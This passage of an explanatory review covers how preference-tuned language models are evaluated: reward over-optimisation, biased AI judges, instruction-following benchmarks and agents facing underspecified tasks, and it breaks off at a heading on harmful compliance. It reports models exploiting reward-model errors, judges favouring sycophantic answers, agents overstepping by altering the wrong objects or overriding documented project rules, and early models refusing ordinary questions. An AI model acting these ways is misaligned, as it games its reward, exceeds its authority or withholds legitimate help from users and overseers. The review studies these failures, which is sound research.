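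In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found the same pattern when small AI judges supplied the reward. Every model eventually earned very high reward from its own judge, but its scores from a much larger judge declined. The decline was greatest for models whose training judge gave verdicts without reasoning first. Models trained with judges that reasoned reached a higher peak and declined less.

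Optimising an imperfect reward does not always make answers worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer, which is harmless because only the differences between scores matter. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the kinds of answers that optimisation moves the model towards.

How far a project can safely optimise also depends on how much preference data it has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their theory gives the best achievable gain as roughly proportional to

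√min(K, ln M)

where *K* is the permitted KL divergence and *M* is the number of comparisons. If *K* is the smaller quantity, further optimisation helps. If ln *M* is smaller, further optimisation mostly exploits the reward model's errors. Doubling the data raises ln *M* by 0.7, so it justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra divergence. By the formula alone, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the best gain by only 40%.

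The measured peaks fitted this square-root curve closely, but a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, so the evidence for diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a model on the reward, and they have not tested the formula with human preferences.

The usual remedy for over-optimisation is to collect new comparisons on the tuned model's answers and retrain the reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this slows it but that the gains shrink with each repetition. Gao and colleagues had predicted these shrinking gains from their curve. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same amount of optimisation into *k* rounds adds a gain proportional to log *k*, so going from two rounds to four helps only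 as much as going from one to two.

### Whether reward-model accuracy predicts the result

Teams want to know which reward model will produce the best language model before they pay for training. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested nine popular, high-scoring reward models and used the results to build a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the researchers used those scores to tune a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, with direct preference optimisation. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the tuned models.

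Four of the nine tuned models scored between 1172 and 1176, no better than the untuned model at 1178. The best scored 1216, which corresponds to a 55% win rate against the untuned model. Larger reward models did not always produce better tuned models. In the InternLM2 family, the model tuned with the 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 31 points higher than the model tuned with the 20-billion-parameter one.

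Accuracy on human preference pairs predicted these scores best of all the metrics tried, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark at the time, correlated negatively. A reward model's ability to reproduce the ranking of 20 well-known chatbots had almost no relation to the outcome. Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories predicted slightly better than its average accuracy, perhaps because training exploits the weak spots. However, the correlation of 0.77 comes from only nine data points, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, and it was selected from many candidates.

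Other studies found weaker links between reward model scores and the quality of the resulting language models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reported a weak positive correlation, and equally accurate reward models produced language models of different quality. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, also found that scores on existing benchmarks were only weakly related to how the optimised models performed.

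Part of the disagreement comes from how the reward model is used. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model can pick the one good answer out of four, on 1,865 mostly new prompts covering areas such as factuality, mathematics and safety. The researchers scored 113 reward models on it and then used each one to choose the best of 16 answers on other benchmarks. The two sets of results correlated at 0.87.

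The correlation was much weaker when the researchers used 17 of the reward models to train a language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm. Very low benchmark scores did predict poor results, but reward models scoring from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good language models, as long as they suited the model in training. Several high-scoring reward models that did not suit it failed to improve it. The model in training came from the Tülu 3 family, and reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct did badly with it, although both derive from Meta's Llama 3.1. Reward models trained on a different set of prompts also did worse. Malik and colleagues advise teams to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

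Even a perfectly accurate reward model can be a poor guide for training. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning also needs the scores to be far enough apart. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this by reward variance, the variance of the scores over the answers a model is likely to give. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a set amount grows at least in proportion to

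(reward variance)^(−1/3)

Suppose a model is equally likely to give each of three answers, listed from best to worst. One reward model scores them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, which is the right order. Another scores them 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1, with the top two reversed. The second reward model's scores have about 1,900 times the variance of the first's, so the minimum training time with the first is about 12 times as long.

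Multiplying all the scores by ten would also raise the variance, so researchers first put reward models on a common scale. On that scale, low variance means that the reward model's scores differ widely only among answers the language model rarely gives. The same reward model can separate one language model's likely answers well and another's badly, which may partly explain why reward models from a different line did poorly in the PPO experiment. Razin and colleagues proved some of their results only for a simplified kind of model, but their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

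### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Many newer reward models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two of them, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than a percentage point on each of three benchmarks. When each supplied the reward for training the same 8-billion-parameter model, the reward rose steadily in both runs. Scores on outside tests kept improving for the model trained with Qwen3-14B but collapsed for the one trained with RRM-32B.

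The researchers examined the reasoning behind correct verdicts. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and a reward model correctly chose the sympathetic answer, but did so because it had bullet points. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on unsound reasons of this kind, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. A stricter score, which counts a correct verdict only if its reasoning is sound, had a correlation of 0.95 with training results on HelpSteer3, while ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 0.37.

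The contrast depends heavily on the one collapse. Across the six other reward models for which Lai and colleagues tabulate training results, the correlations work out at 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter score. Accuracy was thus a fair guide in most cases, but it missed the collapse, which an evaluator would most want to catch. The sample is very small, and the researchers had trained two of the reward models to do well on the stricter score. The standard of sound reasoning also came from another model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and checked the others against them. Reading the explanations behind a few dozen verdicts is still a quick precaution for a project that uses such a reward model.

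### AI judges and their biases

An AI judge can rank models well even if many of its individual verdicts are wrong. Frick and colleagues compared judges with 16,038 Arena votes, leaving out ties. GPT-4o agreed with the voter 68% of the time, yet its ranking of 20 chatbots correlated with the human ranking at 0.96, because random errors largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons. On pairs from the same benchmark, Lai and colleagues measured only 63% agreement for Gemini 3 Pro and 70% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though both are later and much stronger judges. Disagreement among the voters probably limits how often any judge can agree with them.

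Random errors still shrink a win rate towards 50%. If people prefer the new model in a share *w* of comparisons, and the judge picks their choice with probability *q*, the judge's win rate is

qw + (1 − q)(1 − w)

With a *q* of 68%, a win rate of 60% under human judgment is measured as 54%. Errors that consistently favour one model do not cancel out, and they can make a losing model appear to win.

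AI judges, like human raters, can favour an answer because of its position. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, shuffled the order of the answers to reduce this bias, but shuffling leaves the individual verdicts unreliable.

Length bias in AI judges led to the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval in 2024. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that such corrections have since become common, because reward models learn people's preference for long answers. Length is a poor sign of correctness. In tests by Frick and colleagues, a baseline based on verbosity alone picked the correct answer in only 46% of pairs overall and 31% of programming pairs. A judge's instructions also affect its accuracy. Claude 3.5 picked the correct answer to 86% of mathematics problems with one set of instructions and only 63% with another.

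Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to favour answers written by itself or a closely related model. It is a particular risk when a company's older model judges its newer one. In the *R-Align* benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro wrote and applied the standard for sound reasoning, and it also had the lowest rate of unsound reasons on all three datasets. It may reason best, or it may have favoured explanations like its own, which shows how hard the bias can be to rule out. Using a judge from a different developer reduces the risk.

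A judge also has less information about the user than the user does. Ma and colleagues built pairs in which both answers were good in general but only one met a particular user's criteria. The best judge picked the right answer at most 76% of the time. It was not given the user's history, which is also missing in an ordinary evaluation where the judge receives only the prompt.

### Where automated judges depart from people

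*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) isolated five features that might sway a judge: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote an answer to each of 100 questions to exaggerate that feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people compared each pair of answers, and their majority vote was the human verdict. Four reward models and three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) evaluated the same pairs.

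Overall, the models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For reward models, the rate was highest for vagueness and jargon, at over 50%, and lowest for list formatting, at about 15%. Their preference for lists was very strong, but people shared it. An evaluator therefore needs the human votes to tell whether a strong preference for a feature is an error.

The AI judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. RLHF can make a model more sycophantic, and an AI judge would then rate the model as improved when human raters might not. However, the flattery in these pairs was heavy-handed, and the raters had no stake in the question. The experiments on personal advice found that people do reward subtler flattery about their own lives, so human votes are an imperfect standard too.

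Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training data. When only one of two answers contained a list, the people labelling the data chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time, so the reward models could learn to treat a list as a sign of a better answer. Further training on pairs that marked the exaggerated answer as worse reduced the reward models' conflict with people only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

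### Validating a judge

Before trusting a judge, a team should compare its verdicts with human labels on the team's own prompts and its own models' answers. For example, the team could draw 300 comparisons at random and have three people label each one without seeing the judge's verdict. The judge should not be the model that supplied the training reward, because the tuned model has already learned to score well on it.

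The judge should be held to the level of agreement between two people. If two raters agree on 73% of the pairs, a judge that agrees with a single rater on 73% is doing as well as another person would. With 300 pairs, the margin of error is about 5 points. The team should not compare the judge's agreement with the majority vote to the agreement between two individuals. In the earlier example, where each rater picks the generally preferred answer 84% of the time, a judge with the same skill would match the majority on 79% of pairs and wrongly appear better than people.

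The team should show the judge each pair of responses in both orders. If the verdict changes with the order, the team should count the pair as a tie and report how often this happened. To test for particular biases, the team can copy the design of *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, with about 100 pairs for each feature and three raters per pair. Length and sycophancy are good features to start with because preference tuning often changes both.

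High agreement does not guarantee an unbiased win rate, so the team should also compare the two win rates on the labelled sample. Suppose the judge gives the new model 62% over 5,000 comparisons. On the 300 labelled ones it gives 61%, where people, counting one vote per pair, give 55%. The team can correct the large result by the difference:

Corrected win rate = 62% + (55% − 61%) = 56%

When 300 human votes are used to correct a figure based on an AI judge's 5,000 verdicts, the precision gained depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. If they disagree on 27% of the pairs, the corrected figure has a margin of error of about 6 points. The human votes alone would give nearly the same margin, so the judge's verdicts add almost no precision. If they disagree on only 5%, the margin shrinks to about 3 points. An AI judge can therefore replace many human votes on tasks with clear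 criteria, where people and judge nearly always agree. On open-ended tasks, it is more useful for narrowing 30 checkpoints to three, which people then compare.

The team needs to repeat the validation after each round of tuning, with new answers from the new model. Tuning shifts the answers towards what the reward model favours, and the judge may share the reward model's weaknesses. Suppose that after three rounds the judge's agreement with people has fallen from 73% to 62%. If agreement between people has also fallen, the answers are probably closer in quality and so harder to tell apart. If people still agree with one another 73% of the time, the judge has become less reliable on this model's answers. The team should then go back to the last checkpoint that people preferred, even if later ones have a higher reward.

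## Testing whether the model did what the user wanted

A win rate measures how often people or an AI judge preferred one model's answers to another's, but a preferred answer may still ignore half of the request. Evaluators can check more directly whether a model did what the user wanted by listing what the request required and comparing each answer with the list. Some requirements are missing from the user's message because the user took them for granted or did not know about them.

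### Requirements that a program can check

Rules about an answer's form, such as a word limit or a required keyword, are the easiest requirements to test because a short program can check them. IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, made this method standard. Each of its 541 prompts contains one to three such rules (*LIFT*, 2026). However, the rules come from only 25 templates, and by 2025 even some models with 2 billion parameters scored above 80%.

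Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that models had learned the 25 templates rather than the general skill. They built IFBench, which attaches 58 new kinds of rule to prompts from real conversations. One rule requires two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, scored below 50%.

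Scores on IFBench have risen since, but unevenly. In May 2026, the institute behind the benchmark listed Grok 4.20 at 82.9% and three Claude models between 54.3% and 58.6% (Ai2, 2026). One of these, Claude Opus 4.7, was within three points of GPT-5.5 on a broad index of general ability but at least 17 points behind it on IFBench. Evaluators therefore have to test precise instruction following separately rather than infer it from a model's general ability.

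A program that checks only the form of an answer does not measure whether the answer is useful. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a preference-tuned model further, rewarding it only for obeying rules that a program can check. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, but its score on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares whole answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. One prompt was a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit, with a requirement to include certain words, such as "interview" at least five times. The model repeatedly printed the required words in bold.

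The researchers then added a general reward model. An answer that obeyed the rules gained a point if the reward model scored it above a threshold, and lost half a point otherwise. AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6 and IFEval stayed fairly high at 86.1, but most of the gain on IFBench disappeared. Projects that report rule-following should therefore also report whether the answers addressed the request.

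### Several requirements at once

Users often add requirements as a conversation goes on and expect the model to keep to all of them. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this, using 1,245 conversations, each with four to ten user turns and up to three checkable rules. The model under test wrote only the final reply, which had to obey every rule to pass. To exclude impossible tasks, the researchers kept only those that a strong model had solved at least once in eight attempts.

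The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of the tasks, and the average was 25.1%. The average pass rate was 33.4% with one rule, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three, so each extra rule cut the rate by about 39%. Conversation length made no detectable difference, and models obeyed rules from the first message as often as rules from the last. Much longer conversations may be harder, since Xu and colleagues cite a benchmark on which accuracy fell over 50 turns. ComplexIF does not test whether a model recovers from its own earlier mistakes, because another model wrote the earlier replies.

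### Checklists and written specifications

No simple program can decide whether an explanation suits a nervous beginner. For requirements like this, evaluators write a checklist of yes-or-no items, and a person or an AI judge marks each one. The second part of ComplexIF has 1,471 tasks of this kind, with an average of 6.8 items each. Models met 90.6% of the items, but their pass rates for whole tasks ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%. If a model has an independent 90% chance of meeting each of seven items, it will meet all seven only 48% of the time. Evaluators should report both figures, because a response that meets most items can still fail a user who needs all of them.

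Checklist scores also depend on the judge. When Xu and colleagues had three AI judges mark the same answers, a model's pass rate varied by 7.1 points on average, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. A team can use a checklist to compare two models under one judge, but a fixed target such as "pass 80% of tasks" means little unless the team also fixes the judge. The ranking also calls for some caution, because the researchers used the top-ranked model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write the checklist tasks, filter out those it could not solve and serve as one of the three judges.

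Experts can write the checklist items instead. *LIFT* describes two benchmarks that work this way, AdvancedIF, with 1,645 prompts, and ComplexConstraints, with 10 to 40 criteria per prompt. Items can also come from a written behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. The tobacco example would give two items: the answer supplies the business plan, and it does not ask for a justification first. But a specification sets rules for every user, so it will not list the licences this business needs. A checklist covers only what its author thought of, and the user may have overlooked the same things.

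### What the user said and what the task required

Suppose payments at an online shop keep timing out, and the owner asks an AI agent, a model that can use tools and change files, to "add a retry module to pay again". Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, use this case to separate three sets of requirements:

- The stated requirements are what the user asked for, which here is to retry a payment that times out.
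- The true requirements are what the task needs in order to succeed. Here they include charging each order exactly once.
- The inferred requirements are the agent's own working estimate of what the task needs.

The shop's request logs show that when a payment times out, it has usually gone through and only the response was lost. An agent that takes the instruction literally will charge those customers twice. An agent that reads the logs can infer the missing requirement and check for an earlier charge before retrying. The owner misunderstood the fault, so they could not have mentioned this requirement, and they might well approve either version on delivery.

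Annotators read 100 real sessions between users and coding agents to find out how often first instructions are incomplete. In 56% of the sessions (with a margin of error of about 10 points), the first instruction omitted requirements that later proved necessary. The annotators also judged that 52% of the useful requirements users added later could have been inferred before the user mentioned them. The evidence for this included errors and results that appeared during the session, so the share an agent could have inferred at the start may be lower.

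### TiGanEval

Liu and colleagues built TiGanEval, released in October 2026, to measure whether agents find such missing requirements. It has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, such as designing a machine-learning experiment. Each task has five true requirements that the researchers fixed in advance and that a program can check. An agent can discover all five from the project's code and records or by running experiments.

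Every task comes with a full instruction, which states all five requirements, and a partial one, which expresses a simulated user's limited and sometimes mistaken understanding. The partial instruction covers no requirements in 39% of tasks, one requirement in 50% and two in 11%. The project, tools and checks are the same for both, so a gap between the two results reflects what the agent failed to work out for itself.

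After the agent submits its work, a program tests each requirement, recording 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not. The score is the average of the five results, while success is their product:

Success = r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄ × r₅

Work that meets four of the five requirements scores 80% but does not count as a success. If the work fails, the simulated user, played by GPT-5.6-Terra, is told one visible consequence, such as that a customer paid twice, and writes a new instruction. The user never sees the underlying rule. The agent may submit four times if it was given a partial instruction, but only once if it was given a full one.

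The researchers also ran a "literal" version, in which they told agents to treat the partial instruction as complete. In the ordinary partial version, they told agents to treat it as evidence of what the user needed. The table gives the success rates of the eight frontier models.

| Model | Literal, first submission | Partial, first submission | Partial, after four | Full, first submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
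| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1.6% | 4.7% | 28.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0% | 3.1% | 23.4% | 60.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8% | 25.0% | 60.9% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4% | 10.9% | 31.3% | 78.1% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 6.3% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 82.8% |

On the first submission, the models lost between 53 and 67 points of success when they had only the partial instruction. Feedback helped, but after four submissions they were still 16 to 47 points below what they had achieved in one attempt with the full instruction. (Four smaller open models failed most tasks even with full instructions, so their results say little about inference.)

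The loss looks larger on the all-or-nothing measure than when requirements are counted separately. The eight models met 84–94% of individual requirements with full instructions and 42–69% with partial ones, a drop of 23 to 43 points. The drop also depends on how much the instructions leave out. The researchers designed the partial instructions to omit at least three of the five requirements, so the 53-to-67-point drop on the all-or-nothing measure doesn't estimate what a company would lose on its own users' requests.

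Feedback helped less than it might have because agents tended to fix the reported incident without meeting the requirement behind it. They fixed 45% of reported problems by the next submission and another 15% by the one after. The other 40% remained unfixed in both submissions, although the same models had met 84% of those requirements when the full instruction stated them. Agents did worse on requirements that nobody had reported, and no frontier model met more than 18% of its remaining ones without a prompt from the user. Having the agent write a plan first did not raise the success rate of any of the three models tested.

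Liu and colleagues read 100 failed attempts and found that in 72 the agent had mishandled evidence about the requirements. In 25 of these, it replaced a documented project rule with its own. In another 21, it never corrected a violation that a test run had printed. Research tasks were harder than software tasks, partly because a bad choice of control group doesn't crash a program, so the agent has to notice it in the records.

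The simulated user is a weaker part of the design. It is consistent. When the researchers regenerated 30 of its messages five times each, 96% of the new versions conveyed exactly what the user was supposed to have seen. But it responds only to consequences that the researchers wrote in advance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not imitate people who express only part of what they believe, or who add details as they think of them. Real users may also lose patience well before a fourth submission.

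### Whether the model asks the right questions

In TiGanEval the project contains the missing information. When only the user has it, the agent needs to ask. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, tested how well models find out what a user wants before they start work. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical description of acting when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the user's real task.)

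A simulated user opens with a vague request, such as "I need something to keep him busy", when the real task is to buy a particular toy excavator. The model can ask questions for up to 15 turns and decides for itself when to begin the task. After every turn, in a separate thread, it ranks 15 candidate tasks, one of which is the real one. The main measure is how often the real task ranks first when the model commits, and random guessing would achieve this 7% of the time. A second measure rewards a high rank and charges a little for each turn:

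Reward = 1.5 × (1 − (rank − 1) / 14) − 0.02 × turns

If the real task ranks third after five turns, the reward is 1.5 × 0.857 − 0.10, or about 1.19.

Averaged over 14 models, the real task ranked first in 22% of shopping conversations, 28% of those about professional work and 32% of those about computer tasks. Some models asked almost no questions. GPT-5.4, for example, typically committed to an answer within about two turns and identified the right product 13% of the time. But asking more questions was not enough. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, took six to nine turns and reached only 16%. Dai and colleagues ran the models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the results probably understate what the models can do.

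People playing the assistant found the right product 48% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the best model. This comparison used only five products and a less vague opening request, and the 11-point lead has a margin of error of about 18 points. In a more informative follow-up, models guessed the product from the conversations that people had conducted. Their median accuracy was 49.5%, up from about 25% with their own conversations. The models could identify the right product from good answers but were poor at asking the questions that produced them.

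The choice of candidates also affects these figures. Nearly every model identified the right dog treats most of the time, but 13 of the 14 never identified the right travel mug, and only 18% of people did. If a search returns 15 similar mugs, failing to pick the exact one is a mild error. To check the simulator, the researchers replaced it with real people, and accuracy was nearly the same (40.9%, against 42.0%). But those people already knew what they wanted, so the check does not cover users who are still deciding.

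### Whether the model acts when it should ask

A coding agent that guesses wrong about which database to delete can ruin a company. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents UnderSpecBench, which covers 69 kinds of operations work, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. Each kind has 32 versions of the instruction, making 2,208 prompts in total. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its target and how much damage a mistake could do. The computer environment and the correct action are the same in all 32.

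A program compares the environment before and after each run. A safe success means the agent did what was intended and nothing more. An overstep means it changed the wrong object or did something broader than necessary. When an agent takes no action, an AI judge records whether it asked a question, refused or only reported a plan.

Across five combinations of model and agent software, safe successes made up 15.5–36.8% of runs and oversteps 27.0–46.3%. Among runs in which the agent acted, 55.8–67.8% were oversteps. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives this range as a share of all runs.) Performance suffered most when the target was vague. Safe successes made up 67.9% of the agents' actions when the instruction named a unique object, but only 8.6% when it used a phrase like "the old one" and several objects fitted. The potential damage barely affected how often the agents acted, which was 65.5%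 of the time for low-impact operations and 64.0% for high-impact ones.

These rates come from a deliberate stress test. Two-thirds or more of the prompts were vague, the agents ran without human confirmation, and the models were small or are now dated. Ji and colleagues also recorded whether an agent asked a question, but not whether an answer would have led it to the right action. Their safe success rate therefore does not count a sensible question as a success, even when asking is the best response.

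### Inferring a need without exceeding authority

TiGanEval penalises agents for doing only what the user said, and UnderSpecBench penalises them for acting on a guess about what the user meant. Training a model to do well on one could easily make it worse on the other.

The two tests are compatible because they differ in whether the evidence shows what the user wants. TiGanEval's reviewers checked that the project's records point to a single required behaviour for every missing requirement. In UnderSpecBench's vaguest prompts, several objects fit the description equally well. An agent should therefore look for evidence in both cases, then act if the evidence makes the user's intent clear and ask if it does not.

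An agent that finds a need does not always have permission to meet it. In the payment example, the owner asked for a way to retry payments, and checking for an earlier charge is part of doing that properly. The agent might also find in the logs that 40 customers have already paid twice. Refunding them would probably be right, but nobody asked the agent to spend the owner's money that way, so it should report the problem and wait. It should also tell the user when it departs from an explicit instruction. In some TiGanEval tasks, the user proposes a faulty method, such as splitting database text at every comma when some values contain commas. An agent gets credit for using a better method, but the benchmark checks only the finished work, not whether the agent told the user about the change.

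To test whether a model acts when the user's need is clear and asks when it isn't, an evaluator can write each case in two versions, one with records that show what the user needs and one without that evidence. Suppose model A acts correctly in 80 of 100 clear cases and asks in 70 of 100 unclear ones, while model B acts correctly in 90 and asks in 20. A test with only clear cases would favour B, although B guesses in most of the unclear ones. The evaluator needs to report both rates, because a model that always asks would pass every unclear case and fail every clear one.

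### Whether benchmarks can establish alignment in deployment

Every test described so far uses an artificial setting. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that this limits what a developer may conclude. They describe a deployed system's behaviour as

B = f(M, S, C)

where *M* is the model, *S* is the software and instructions around it, and *C* is the context, including who uses it and who supervises it. For example, two clinics might install the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model, while the other first makes the model ask about allergies and current medicines. Testing the model alone cannot distinguish the two systems, though one is clearly safer for patients.

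In an audit published in May 2026, two trained coders rated 16 benchmarks, including IFEval and Chatbot Arena, on eight aspects of interaction. None measured whether an answer helps users check it for themselves, for instance by stating its assumptions. Only one covered users' control over how the model works, and only partly. The four benchmarks designed around interaction mostly covered different aspects of it.

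The researchers also gave three models four system prompts and collected 180 transcripts. Asking for help with checking in the system prompt raised Claude Opus 4.7's rating on that aspect from 0.42 to the maximum of 2.00, but GPT-4o's rating stayed at 0.33. Developers cannot assume that a prompt that works for one model will work for another.

No test of one component can establish how the whole system behaves. UnderSpecBench provides some evidence of how much the rest of the system matters. The model Codex-5.1-mini asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs with one company's agent software and in 10.5% with another's, a difference that no test of the model alone would reveal. But the differences between models were larger. Within the same software, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. Dai and colleagues likewise found that a model commits to a task at a very similar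 point in shopping, professional work and computing. Testing the model alone can therefore rule out a poor candidate, but the team still has to test the finished product.

The audit has weaknesses. It includes knowledge tests such as MMLU-Pro, which were not designed to measure interaction, and three of its eight aspects draw on the researchers' own earlier work. Since the audit, TiGanEval and the study by Dai and colleagues have narrowed that gap by measuring how models handle incomplete requests, but neither measures whether users can check the result. The 180 transcripts came from written prompts with no real users, so they show that behaviour changes with the system prompt but not that users benefited.

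### Completion, corrections and rework

A company with a live product can also observe what happens to its users. Vishwarupe and colleagues caution that ordinary product statistics, such as clicks and return visits, reflect the company's goals more than the user's. They propose, but have not yet run, a study that would measure whether the result met requirements the user never stated, and whether the user or the system noticed and corrected mistakes. To measure who made the corrections, they suggest the ratio of those the user began to those the system began. Evaluators also need the raw counts, because the ratio improves if a system makes more mistakes and fixes them itself.

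Users send follow-up messages to correct the model, but also to tell it to continue or to ask for something new. A reviewer can sort these messages as Liu and colleagues' annotators did, by asking whether the agent could have inferred the requirement from what was already available. The number of avoidable corrections per session then measures how much work the model's misunderstandings caused. A fall in that number alone doesn't show that the model improved, because users also stop correcting a model when they give up or fail to notice its mistakes.

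Some mistakes that nobody noticed at first show up later as rework, when users reopen or redo finished jobs. To compare rework between its old and new models, a company could, for example, randomly assign users to one or the other and follow 200 sessions with each for 30 days.

| Measure | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user accepted the result | 140 (70%) | 148 (74%) |
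| Avoidable corrections per session | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Accepted results that users later reopened or redid | 21 of 140 (15%) | 37 of 148 (25%) |
| Sessions with an accepted result and no rework | 119 (59.5%) | 111 (55.5%) |

The new model looks better on the day of the session, with more accepted results and fewer corrections, but slightly fewer of its results last a month. The 4-point gain in acceptance and the 4-point loss in lasting results are both within their margins of error, which are about 9 or 10 points. The 10-point rise in rework only just exceeds its margin, but it is reason enough to read the 37 reopened jobs before releasing the model more widely. They would include the payment module that charges people twice, because the shop's owner accepted it on the first day and learned of the fault only when customers checked their bank statements.

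## Measuring safety alongside preference

Many safety failures produce no complaint from the user. Someone who asks for a convincing phishing email and gets one is satisfied, and the people it harms never see the conversation. Evaluators therefore test for harm separately, with prompts and situations chosen to provoke it.

### Why a high win rate is weak evidence of safety

Raters mostly see ordinary prompts. If one request in 10,000 could lead to serious harm, a comparison on 500 randomly drawn prompts has a 95% chance of including none. The few dangerous answers that do appear barely change the win rate.

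Raters may also prefer the harmful answer. InstructGPT's raters put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, and by that standard a working phishing email is better than a refusal. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic measured this conflict in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), using two separate sets of comparisons. In one, crowd workers asked a model for help and picked the more helpful of two replies. In the other, workers tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The main dataset had about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons.

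A reward model trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other, so the helpfulness model usually preferred the reply that the other workers had marked as more harmful. Reward models trained on both sets learned to favour help in ordinary conversations and refusal in dangerous ones, and larger models did this better. Language models trained with these rewards could still become overcautious. Some early versions responded to any vaguely sensitive question by advising people to seek professional help. Bai and colleagues suspected that their data was the cause, since workers who always pick the worse reply never show the model what a very good reply to a harmful request looks like.

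### What later training methods changed

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, from later in 2022, replaced human judgments of harmlessness with a model's judgments based on written principles. Crowd workers had been rewarding evasive replies, so the researchers told them that if two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that explained its objection. At a given level of helpfulness, the resulting models were less harmful than the earlier ones.

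*Safe RLHF* (2023) kept human votes but trained two models on them, a reward model *r* for helpfulness and a cost model *c* for harm. Training then maximises

average r(x, y) − λ × average c(x, y)

and adjusts λ as it goes. If the average cost is above a set limit, λ rises and harm weighs more heavily; if it is below, λ falls. Developers no longer have to guess the right mixture of data in advance. But the limit applies to an average, so a model can satisfy it and still give a catastrophic answer once in a while.

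OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method that scores a model's reply by multiplying its helpfulness by its safety. Earlier models learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then complied or refused, which works badly when the same question, such as how to ignite fireworks, could come from a hobbyist or a bomber. To illustrate with invented scores, a complete technical answer to that question might earn 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1 and a flat refusal 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.1, while general safety guidance that points to licensed suppliers earns 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.6. Evaluators of such a model have to grade the content of its replies, because counting refusals would miss most of the difference between them.

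These methods have eased the conflict. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refused fewer harmless ones. But the balance still needs attention with each release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card for the next models, reports that OpenAI found they had become easier to trick into harmful answers and adjusted where they refuse high-risk requests.

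### Harmful compliance

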